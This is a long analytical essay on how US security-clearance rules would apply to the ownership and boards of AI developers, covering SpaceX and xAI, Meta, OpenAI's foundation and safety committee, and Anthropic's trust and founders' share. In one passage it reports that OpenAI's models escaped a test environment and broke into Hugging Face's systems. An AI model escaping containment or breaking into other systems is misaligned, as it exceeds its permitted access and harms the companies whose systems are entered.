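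The SpaceX case is good evidence that a company can do secret work its founder is not supposed to see, but it doesn't establish that the founder will stay out, because the best account of the arrangement includes officials who doubted that he had. It also can't show how officials would treat other founders, because the military has few alternatives to SpaceX. Warren stressed this in a later letter about the military's dependence on the company for Space Force operations and spy satellites. That dependence gave officials an obvious reason to be more lenient, though no public evidence shows that they were. An AI lab would have less bargaining power if an agency could replace its models with a competitor's.

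Musk has also shown why no board could truthfully promise that he could not affect government work. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, he said SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. He soon backed down. Dragon is not a classified program, but a founder who can threaten to withdraw it could make the same threat about a classified one.

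Foreign governments can also put pressure on SpaceX through Musk. In 2024 Brazil's supreme court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in a dispute with X, which Musk owned separately at the time. SpaceX's prospectus warns investors that something similar could happen again, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Adjudicators worry about similar pressure when an applicant has foreign business interests, though in this case the target was the company's property rather than its secrets.

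### Who controls xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to SpaceX. It acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so the mergers did not change who had the final say. They did move xAI under a company that has held facility clearances for years.

According to *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), every xAI co-founder except Musk had left by May 2026, and Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX senior vice president, was in charge.

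SpaceX's board therefore sits above the lab. Musk chairs it, and Gwynne Shotwell, the president and chief operating officer, is the only other SpaceX executive on it. Five of the outside directors are investors: Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein, Antonio Gracias, Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. Another outside director, Donald Harrison, is an executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia became the ninth director in June, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO*, which describes several of the others as longtime allies of Musk.

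Several directors have other ties to Musk's businesses. Ehrenpreis sits on Tesla's board, and Gracias and Jurvetson used to. Gracias also runs the investment firm Valor, which is involved in three leases of AI infrastructure by xAI subsidiaries, worth about $20.2 billion in total, according to a Reuters factbox in Business Reporter. These ties would not prevent a director from getting a clearance, but they make the board less likely to question Musk. Any director who did question him could lose the seat at the next annual election.

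Officials could let SpaceX exclude all seven outside directors, as they could at any other corporation. If Harrison applied for a clearance, he would have more to explain than most applicants because he is also a director of Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator. The prospectus lists two board committees, one for auditing and one for pay and nominations, and does not include classified work among the main duties of either. Lockheed Martin has a committee of independent directors with clearances. If neither Musk nor any outside director has access to a program, Shotwell, who works for Musk, could be the only board member who knows what the program does.

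This could now happen with AI. The prospectus describes the company's government contracts as including artificial intelligence products. If an intelligence agency wanted xAI's engineers to adapt Grok within a special access program, Musk might not be able to learn what his own lab was building.

If xAI remains a separate legal entity and needs classified information, officials would have to process xAI separately from SpaceX. Nicolls could be xAI's senior management official only if he had final authority over its operations. Officials might doubt that anyone but Musk has that authority at a company Musk controls.

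### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61% of its votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. If Meta sought a facility clearance, he would need a personnel clearance both as chairman and as chief executive. Even if he gave up both posts, he could still elect every director, so officials would have good reason to keep him on the list of key management personnel who must be cleared.

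Adjudicators would probably ask Zuckerberg about Meta's large advertising revenue from Chinese companies, as Tesla's factory concerned them in Musk's case. Musk's experience suggests that this would slow the clearance process but not stop it. But he might prefer not to disclose his finances, travel and foreign contacts to the government, and nobody can compel him to apply.

Meta has been moving toward military customers. In 2024 it let American defense agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, and in 2025 it announced it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, to build headsets for soldiers. Neither step means Meta holds a facility clearance, since agencies can run a downloaded model themselves and Anduril could do the classified part of the headset work.

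Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so if officials would not clear Zuckerberg, it could refuse classified contracts and keep him.

### Putting the classified work in a subsidiary

A company that cannot clear its founder, or would rather not try, can move its classified work into a subsidiary. The subsidiary has its own board, chief executive and security staff, and the people in its key posts get clearances. Both boards then pass resolutions that exclude the parent. Since the founder is neither chief executive nor chair of the subsidiary, the automatic clearance requirements for those two posts don't apply to the founder. According to Fletcher, some companies create subsidiaries exclusively for government business and design them around the demands of classified work.

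The subsidiary has to take the contract in its own name, because a parent that signed it and subcontracted the work to the subsidiary would need the clearance it was trying to avoid. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a prime contractor to have a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor will see anything classified.

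The subsidiary also needs enough cleared employees of its own to run its security program. If it shares a site with its parent, the two can share security services under a written agreement that officials approve. For a small project, an agency can request a limited facility clearance that covers a single, narrowly defined contract, provided the agency formally accepts the risk. A limited clearance doesn't help with the founder, because the company must still meet the other requirements, including having a cleared senior management official.

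Johns Hopkins University reportedly did something similar with its Applied Physics Laboratory, so an organization can separate a leader from classified work without removing him. But a founder with most of the votes answers to nobody in the company, unlike a university president, who answers to the trustees.

Two AI developers have separate entities for government business. Google created Google Public Sector in 2022 to serve American public agencies and schools. Its first permanent chief executive, Karen Dahut, came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does a great deal of classified work. In June 2025, the Defense Department announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI's entity, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. The department did not name the LLC's managers or mention a facility clearance in the announcement.

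These facts prove that both companies can sign government contracts through a separate entity, but not that either parent is an excluded parent. A company might create one for accounting reasons, or to keep federal purchasing rules from applying to its other business. The resolutions that would settle the matter go to DCSA, and private companies have little reason to publish them, unlike the public universities whose boards vote on theirs in open meetings.

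Excluding a founder from a cleared subsidiary keeps the founder from learning its secrets, provided everyone obeys the rules, but the founder can still control the people who keep them. A founder who never attends the subsidiary's meetings can replace its directors and decide how much money it gets, which engineers it can borrow and whether it continues to exist.

The government demands more when the owner is foreign. Besides board resolutions, the measures Fletcher lists include special security agreements, proxy agreements, and side agreements on matters such as visits and electronic communications between the companies. Under a proxy agreement, US citizens with clearances vote the foreign owner's shares, and the owner keeps a say in only a few large decisions, such as selling the company. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British defense contractor, operates under a special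 security agreement, which is less strict. The parent can have representatives on the board, but they serve alongside outside directors who are US citizens with clearances.

An American founder could adopt something like a proxy agreement by giving cleared trustees the right to vote the parent's shares in the subsidiary. This would make the promise of exclusion far more believable, because the founder could no longer dismiss the subsidiary's board. The ordinary rules for excluded parents don't require it, and few founders would volunteer.

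### Where the subsidiary solution fails

A subsidiary works well when the classified information comes from the government. If an intelligence agency wants a lab's model to search the agency's classified files, the parent can send a copy of its model weights to the subsidiary, whose engineers install the model on the agency's network and train it further on the files. The retrained copy stays on that network, and nothing classified has to go back to the parent. The founder can still see the original model and the unclassified facts about the contract.

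This arrangement would make the model harder to fix. If the model kept misreading a certain kind of document, the subsidiary might be able to tell the parent's researchers only that it made errors on long tables. The researchers would have to guess the cause and send an improved version. Still, software companies often have to fix problems that customers won't fully describe.

The government has not extended the clearance rules to the weights of a lab's best models. If it did, the parent's board could not truthfully resolve that the parent "will not have" access to those weights, because the parent's researchers train them, its data centers store them and its revenue comes from running them for customers.

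The lab could try to fix this by moving its researchers, data centers and commercial service into the subsidiary, which would leave the parent as a shell that held the subsidiary's shares. The company would comply with the rule, but a founder who wanted to keep running the lab would have to become the subsidiary's chief executive and get a clearance. Otherwise, the founder would keep their votes in the parent but have no operations to manage.

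Training the model in the parent and transferring the weights to the subsidiary afterward would not help much. The parent's staff would have had access to the weights for months. Even if they deleted every copy, they would still have the data, the code and the experience to train the model again.

A more plausible division would give the subsidiary only the strongest unreleased models, while the parent sold weaker ones. But labs often train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones, so officials would have to decide whether a model made this way could leave the subsidiary. If they said no, the parent would lose its next product. The founder would also have to approve billions of dollars for training runs without being allowed to examine the results.

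At xAI, the outcome would depend on how the government chose to protect the weights. If it classified them as Top Secret and Musk still held his Top Secret clearance, he could remain in charge. If it put them in a special access program, he would need access that SpaceX's lawyers reportedly told the company not to request. Without it, he could still hold most of the votes at xAI but would not be allowed to see its best models.

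The government could avoid much of this by restricting who may copy or handle the weights, which a chief executive rarely needs to do. That would depart from the NISPOM, which requires the person in charge to hold a clearance even if they never open a classified file.

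## OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the company's directors

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's board, much as Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies' boards through their shares. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. One of the foundation's committees can also stop the company from releasing a model. A rule that makes a company either clear its owner or declare the owner harmless is hard to apply to a foundation with those two powers.

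No public document shows that OpenAI Group, or its separate entity for government business, holds a facility clearance. The structure described here is documented, but how officials would treat each post is an inference.

### Shares, votes and the attorneys general

OpenAI adopted its present structure on October 28, 2025. At that point the foundation held 26% of the company's equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant that will bring it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and has little to do with its 26% stake.

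Two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, reviewed the change. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the detailed terms. Apart from those on the safety committee, these matter most here:

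- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only the foundation's board can decide to give them up.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
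- The company must give the foundation the research, models and staff support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights.
- Members of one foundation committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings.

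The memorandum has no exception for classified information.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" for developing and deploying models at the foundation and the companies it controls. It can order fixes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The memorandum also called for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

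*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI ordinarily decides whether a model is ready. An internal group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. The committee acts as the check on that decision and does not ordinarily make it.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance and counts it as encouraging, though neither the models nor the reasons are public.

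OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or explained what it counts as "safety and security". Security could matter more than safety for the clearance rule, because a committee that reviews how the company protects its models and networks may also be reviewing how it protects the government's secrets.

### Who sits on the two boards

The foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's board.

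| Director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Director | Director and chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Director | Director |
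| Robin Vince | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Director, chair of the safety committee | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Director, member of the safety committee | Non-voting observer |

Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. OpenAI's page on its structure still shows the older list of directors.

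Christiano joined in September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation describes his role at the company as a non-voting observer. Its account should prevail over Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), which reported that he was joining the boards of both organizations. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models. He is to recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

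The attorneys general wanted some separation between the boards. Kolter may not sit on the company's board while he chairs the committee, and by late October 2026 a second foundation director also had to be off the company's board. Christiano meets that condition as Delaware's officials summarized it, but California's wording is "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. If "current" means a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count. That reading is rather literal, and a person who has never sat on the company's board probably separates the boards better than one who has just left it.

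### Applying the rule to each post

Suppose OpenAI Group itself took on classified work and a sponsor put it forward for a facility clearance.

Altman would need a personnel clearance if officials identified him as the senior management official, which is likely for a chief executive who makes the final decision on releases. Taylor would need one because the Defense Department's guidance requires the chair to have one. The facility security officer and the insider threat official would also need clearances, though one employee could hold both posts.

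The seven other company directors would all go on the list of key management personnel, but officials could let the board exclude each of them, as they commonly do with outside directors. A government or military background does not change this. Nakasone is a retired Army general, but whether he would need a clearance depends on his powers at OpenAI and any access his work requires. His career also does not show whether he holds a clearance now.

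Kolter and Christiano are harder cases. A non-voting observer has no authority over the company, so the observer's seat alone would give officials little reason to require a clearance. An uncleared observer would have to leave when the discussion became classified. But both men also sit on the committee with the approval right. The listing test in the eCFR text covers only a company's own "officials", and a foundation director is not obviously one. DCSA could reasonably conclude that someone who can stop the company's main product has management authority whatever their title. It could then ask the company to list the committee's members, or deal with them through the foundation.

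The other nine foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they raise no separate question as individuals. Any question about what they do together as the foundation's board concerns the foundation.

OpenAI's newest link to the military is a person who holds none of these posts. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He will advise senior leaders and help staff understand what national security institutions need. Because the role is advisory and carries no authority, it would probably not put him on the list of key management personnel. He might need a clearance for his work, but that would not help the foundation's directors learn anything.

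### Is a 26% shareholder a parent?

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an owner is a parent if it holds a majority of the votes for directors, whatever its share of the equity. If only the Class N shares carry a vote for directors, the foundation owns all of the company's voting securities and is its parent, even though Microsoft holds a larger stake.

One clause in California's memorandum complicates this. It requires the foundation's approval before the company creates or issues shares that carry a vote on the election of directors, but exempts some Class B shares. The exemption suggests that Class B shares carry such a vote, which would be hard to reconcile with the foundation's "sole" power to appoint directors. The company's certificate of incorporation would be needed to determine what voting rights Class B shares have. If they do carry a vote for directors, and officials count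 shares rather than the power to appoint, the foundation might narrowly fall outside the definition.

The foundation is probably a parent, and officials would probably look closely at it even if it were not. DCSA treats a power as control even if nobody has used it, and an entity that chooses the whole board plainly has control.

The answer could change if OpenAI goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The foundation can appoint directors only while it holds the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that this power and the committee's contractual rights would remain in place after a public offering.

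### Whether officials would clear or exclude it

The rule for the agencies that run the program, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, generally requires a parent to be eligible for access to classified information before officials consider its subsidiaries. When the subsidiary will do all the classified work, officials may instead exclude the parent from access. The Defense Department's manual requires them to exclude the parent unless it has its own need for access.

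The foundation makes grants and oversees the company. It has no known government contract, so exclusion would be the natural starting point. At the trial where Kolter testified, Taylor gave the company a useful argument for exclusion by calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this description omits the foundation's oversight role. A lawyer who repeated Taylor's description to DCSA would contradict OpenAI's assurances to two states that the foundation is heavily involved in the company's work.

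If the foundation were excluded, Altman and Taylor would still hold clearances through the company. They could not share what they learned with the foundation's board, even though both sit on it and Taylor runs its meetings. Both boards would have to pass resolutions, and nine people would vote on both.

### The promise an excluded foundation would have to support

The company could honor the promise of no access by keeping classified information away from the foundation. But it is difficult to see how the company's board could truthfully promise that the foundation is in no position to "adversely affect" classified work when the foundation's committee can stop a model.

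Suppose the company retrains a model on an agency's secret files, and classified tests show that the new version gives analysts dangerously confident wrong answers. Altman, who has a clearance, decides that it is good enough to deliver. An uncleared committee learns that the version is ready but may not see the tests. If the committee approves the model, its approval means very little because it has not seen the evidence. If it refuses for that reason, the company misses its delivery, and a parent that was supposed to be harmless has affected the performance of a classified contract.

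There are decent arguments on the other side. Every excluded parent can replace its subsidiary's directors, yet officials accept exclusions, so the promise evidently allows the parent some power. Officials might also read "adversely affect" as covering only interference with the protection of secrets. The committee's best-documented power is to halt a "release", which might not include giving a customized model to a single agency.

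The last argument depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum describes the committee's remit as "model development and deployment", and putting a model on an agency's network is deployment in the ordinary sense. The comparison with other parent companies is also weaker than it looks, because an ordinary parent that objects to a subsidiary's decision has to replace the subsidiary's directors and wait for the new ones to act, whereas the committee can intervene on the day the decision is made.

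The severity of the conflict would depend on which template OpenAI signed. Under the narrower one, in the Defense Department's manual, the committee would lose its say over the security of the classified project but could still argue that a model was unsafe. The broader one, in DCSA's handbook, makes the subsidiary fully independent in performing classified contracts, so OpenAI could not honor it while giving the committee an approval right over safety and security on those contracts.

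Moving the work into a subsidiary, such as the OpenAI entity that already signs government contracts, would not help either. The committee's authority extends to the foundation's "controlled affiliates", so it would still cover the work.

Removing classified work from the committee's authority would be the simplest fix for federal officials but the worst for the states. Under the memorandum the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so OpenAI would break a commitment and have to give California advance notice. The rule does not require removing this authority, since the promise about doing no harm applies only to people and entities that a company excludes. A company may give someone with a clearance as much power over classified work as it likes. OpenAI has three better options: clear the whole foundation board, clear only the committee, or limit the classified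 work so that the committee's power rarely applies to it.

### Clearing the foundation and its whole board

If the foundation held a facility clearance and all eleven directors held personnel clearances, nobody would have to promise that the foundation was harmless. The committee could see the tests and stop the model, and the foundation would keep all its powers under the agreements with the states.

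To qualify, however, the foundation would first need a sponsor and a legitimate government reason for access under the Code of Federal Regulations, and it is unclear whether overseeing a subsidiary would be reason enough. It would also need its own senior management official, an employee with ultimate authority over its operations. As of September 2026 the foundation had not appointed a chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain, and had made its first full-time hires only in March. Chairing the board would not by itself qualify Taylor for the role.

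OpenAI also could not insist on eleven clearances. Officials decide who needs one, and they might clear the chair and exclude most of the others, as they do elsewhere. Even if they agreed to process everyone, a single refusal would leave one director unable to see the evidence, which would be a particular problem if that director sat on the safety committee. The foundation could keep the director on its board but would have to either move them off the committee or accept that one of the committee's members could not see the evidence.

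Nothing in the California memorandum forbids this. But the attorneys general agreed to a structure in which the foundation's board is responsible for the mission, and federal officials would in practice gain a say in which directors could fully carry out that responsibility. A candidate who expected a long investigation into their finances and foreign contacts might decline to join the board.

The states would still get their meetings and notices but would learn less from them. At present, an uncleared foundation director can tell California's officials everything the director knows about a safety decision, subject to the usual business confidences. A cleared director might be unable to explain why the committee had stopped a model. The attorneys general and their staff would need federal permission to hear the reason. A federal agency could grant it, but the agreements don't oblige any agency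 to do so, because no federal agency signed them.

### Clearing only the committee

Clearing Kolter, Christiano and any other members of the committee would be easier, and it would give the information to the people with the power to call a halt. The arrangement resembles the cleared committees at defense contractors, with the awkward difference that OpenAI's committee belongs to the parent, whereas Lockheed Martin's is part of the contractor's own board.

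It is then unclear who would put its members forward for clearance. If they were directors of OpenAI Group, they could be cleared as the company's own key management personnel, but the agreements with both states bar Kolter, as the committee's chair, from the company's board. Adding Christiano to that board would eliminate the second foundation-only seat unless another director left it.

The company could instead list the committee's members because of the approval right, and ask DCSA to treat them as people with authority over the company's operations. The regulation's broad test plausibly allows this, but no published guidance covers it. Alternatively, the foundation could obtain its own clearance, clear the committee and the chair, and exclude the other directors one by one. That would fit the rules better, but an employee would again have to serve as the foundation's senior management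 official.

If the committee's members were cleared and the foundation were formally excluded, OpenAI and DCSA would also need a written arrangement that let the cleared members use the committee's power on classified matters without informing the rest of the foundation's board. When Kolter halts a release, he acts as a foundation director and uses a power that belongs to the foundation, but the resolution would describe the foundation as unable to affect classified work.

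Even a cleared committee might struggle to use the information it was allowed to see. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The campaign raised this after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the incident. No secrecy law prevented anyone from telling it. On a classified project, the members would depend on the company's cleared employees for information unless the foundation hired its own cleared staff.

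This option would preserve the committee's promised power to halt a model better than the foundation's promised wider control. The full board could still replace the company's directors, but most of its members would not know why the committee had stopped a project or let one go ahead. For the states, the result would be much the same as clearing everyone, except that fewer of the foundation's directors would be withholding information. Those directors would be the committee's members, along with Altman and Taylor, who would hold clearances through the company. Any other director who met with California officials might know nothing about the subject.

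Kolter's right to information creates another problem if he is not cleared. He is entitled to whatever the company regularly shares with its board, and to anything more it shares with the board on AI safety and security. If only Altman and Taylor received classified material, the company could argue that it had never shared the material with the board and so did not have to share it with Kolter. But he may also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. If the company set up a cleared committee of its own directors, the agreements would entitle him to attend meetings that federal law barred him from. Federal law would take precedence, and OpenAI would have to explain the change to the two states that had negotiated his right to attend.

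### Narrowing the classified work

OpenAI could also avoid most of the conflict by limiting the work it agrees to do. It could offer agencies only models that the committee had already reviewed in unclassified form. If an agency ran such a model on its own network and OpenAI's staff saw nothing classified, the company might not need a facility clearance. If a few engineers had to help with installation, the classified work could be confined to that task, and the agency could then request a limited clearance for that contract alone.

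The promise about the foundation would then be much closer to the truth. The committee could decide which ordinary models the company offers to anyone, but would have no say in how cleared engineers installed one at an agency. For most contracts this seems the best of the three options, because it leaves the foundation's powers almost unchanged and requires no unusual favor from DCSA.

It works less well after delivery. If researchers later found a serious flaw in the model, the committee might want the company to withdraw it everywhere, but an agency in the middle of an operation would want to keep it. A contract could protect the classified work by guaranteeing the agency continued use, but this would limit the committee's power over that copy. California could regard that limit as a material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI would do better to settle this before signing, with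 the committee's approval and notice to the state.

The states would keep access to the most information under this option. The committee's review of the underlying model, the reasons for any delay and the general terms of the contract could all stay unclassified. The states would still not learn how the agency used the model.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows why that matters. In an internal memo reported by Fortune (2026), Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said that new language would bar intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. A foundation director without a clearance could read that language if the document was unclassified, but information about whether the Pentagon was complying with it might be classified. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed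 the agreement. Limiting the company's access to classified information would make clearances easier to avoid, but it could leave nobody at OpenAI able to check the Pentagon's compliance.

Narrowing would no longer be an option if the government classified the model weights, because the classified work would then be the company's main business. The foundation's right to use the company's models and research would also conflict with its exclusion. The foundation's board has the final say over what support the foundation reasonably needs, but it could not use that power to obtain weights the foundation had formally promised never to have. OpenAI would have to get the foundation cleared or negotiate new terms with Delaware and California.

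## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share

OpenAI's foundation can choose the company's directors and halt its models. At Anthropic, by contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes most of the directors, while a company owned by seven founders has a bare majority of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. Each acts through a single share that carries no right to profits. The officials who wrote the clearance rule had owners and managers in mind, and neither the trust nor the founders' company clearly fits either category.

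As with OpenAI, the documents show who elects whom, but how DCSA would treat each post is an inference.

### One share for the trust, one for the founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock. Under the prospectus, Anthropic would issue the founders' share immediately before completing its public offering and authorize the employees' shares on completion.

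| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
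| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created the trust because it thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public. The trustees were meant to provide that accountability. The design relied on a special class of shares from the start, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

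The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. Lichtenberg names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined that month. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its stock and are independent of its management and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

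The founders' share belongs to the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's initial members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder keeps a say in the LLC even after giving away 98% of their stock.

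The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can in practice fill the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), listed six directors in early October. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the trust's seats, and the others were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. The trust had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May, so it had chosen only half of the sitting directors. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

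### Who can overrule the trust

The trust would matter less to DCSA and others if shareholders could take away its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, argued that they apparently could and complained that the details were unclear. Anthropic's original design did let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

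By October 2026 the company's certificate of incorporation contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The prospectus added votes for the founders and employees that take effect with the public offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees would presumably take part through the Class E stock. On that reading, the founders and employees could together end the trust's majority.

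For clearance purposes, the trust looks less like a controlling owner if other people can overrule it. The Founder LLC then looks more like one, because it elects three directors and can take part in overruling the trust, which elects the other four.

The balance would shift again if the founders left, because their share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Corporate lawyers call this a "classified board", a term unrelated to classified information. Anthropic would have to report the change in control to DCSA, and officials who had seen the trust as one influence among several might now see it as the only lasting one.

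### The rule, post by post

If Anthropic itself holds or seeks a facility clearance, officials would probably treat its leaders as follows.

| Post | Holder | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Dario Amodei | Clearance, as senior management official |
| Chair and president | Daniela Amodei | Clearance, under Defense Department guidance |
| Lead independent director, elected by the trust | Reed Hastings | Exclusion, unless he can preside in the chair's place |
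| Other directors elected by the trust | Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | Exclusion, unless the board wants them to oversee classified work |
| Director not elected by the trust | Yasmin Razavi | Exclusion |
| Trustees | Neil Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | No clearance; exclusion of the trust as an owner |
| Founder LLC | Seven co-founders | Exclusion of the LLC; members' clearances depend on their jobs |

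The facility security officer and the insider threat official would need clearances too, as at any contractor.

The rule clearly applies to the Amodeis, but the outcome is uncomfortable. If Anthropic cleared only the leaders it had to, the only directors who knew about its classified work would be a brother and sister who are both founders and executives. The two security officials would also know about it, but they are employees and could hardly act as a check on the chief executive.

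Liddell and Narasimhan have the strongest reason to want more than the minimum, since they make up the board's safety and risk committee. The government now measures the hacking abilities of frontier models through a classified process, so the committee could end up overseeing a risk without being allowed to read the best evidence about it. Liddell once worked in the Trump White House, but that does not show whether he has a clearance now. Narasimhan runs Novartis, a Swiss drug company, and would have to explain that tie to adjudicators, though a Swiss tie should concern them much less than a Chinese one.

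Officials could let the board exclude each of the trust's directors individually. But once the trust fills its empty seat, its four directors could together dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the prescribed resolution does not address that combined power. The founders' share would protect his board seat but not his job.

### Which share makes a parent?

Under the NISPOM, a parent is an owner with a majority of the voting securities. At Anthropic, unlike at an ordinary company, whether an owner has a majority depends on whether one counts shares, votes or the directors the owner can elect.

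Neither the trust nor the Founder LLC is close to being the parent by number of shares. Each has one share, out of a total of roughly 17 billion implied by Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The Founder LLC is the parent by votes on general matters, with 50.1%, while the trust is the parent by directors, with four of seven.

Counting shares would let any company escape the rule by putting all its votes into one share, so officials are unlikely to rely on that alone. Counting directors seems the most sensible method, because the definition of a voting security depends on the vote for directors. Nasdaq's rules offer some support for this, as KSL reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" on the exchange. But DCSA does not have to follow a stock exchange, and could decide that the Founder LLC also needs attention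 because it holds the general majority.

Officials probably would not want to clear either the trust or a holding company whose main asset is one share. The trust faces the same obstacles as OpenAI's foundation, since it has no known government contracts and its trustees are not employees who could serve as senior management official. The same obstacles apply to the holding company. Excluding both is the natural result, so it matters less whether officials call them parents.

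The rule raises a similar question about individuals. An official belongs on the list of key management personnel if they have a "majority interest or stock", but it is unclear whether votes without any right to profits count as an interest. The argument against counting them is that an interest in a company usually means a financial stake. On that reading, no founder has a majority, since each holds about 240 million Class A shares and all seven together own only about a tenth of Anthropic, most of which they have pledged to give away. The argument for counting votes is that the rule is about influence, which comes from votes. But even then, the majority belongs to the LLC, which no single founder controls. The ownership test therefore covers nobody at Anthropic on either reading, which leaves the authority test.

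### Do the trustees have authority?

The authority test covers "direct or indirect" power to influence how a company is managed. The trustees have indirect power because they can dismiss four of the seven people who supervise management, and this power counts even if they don't use it.

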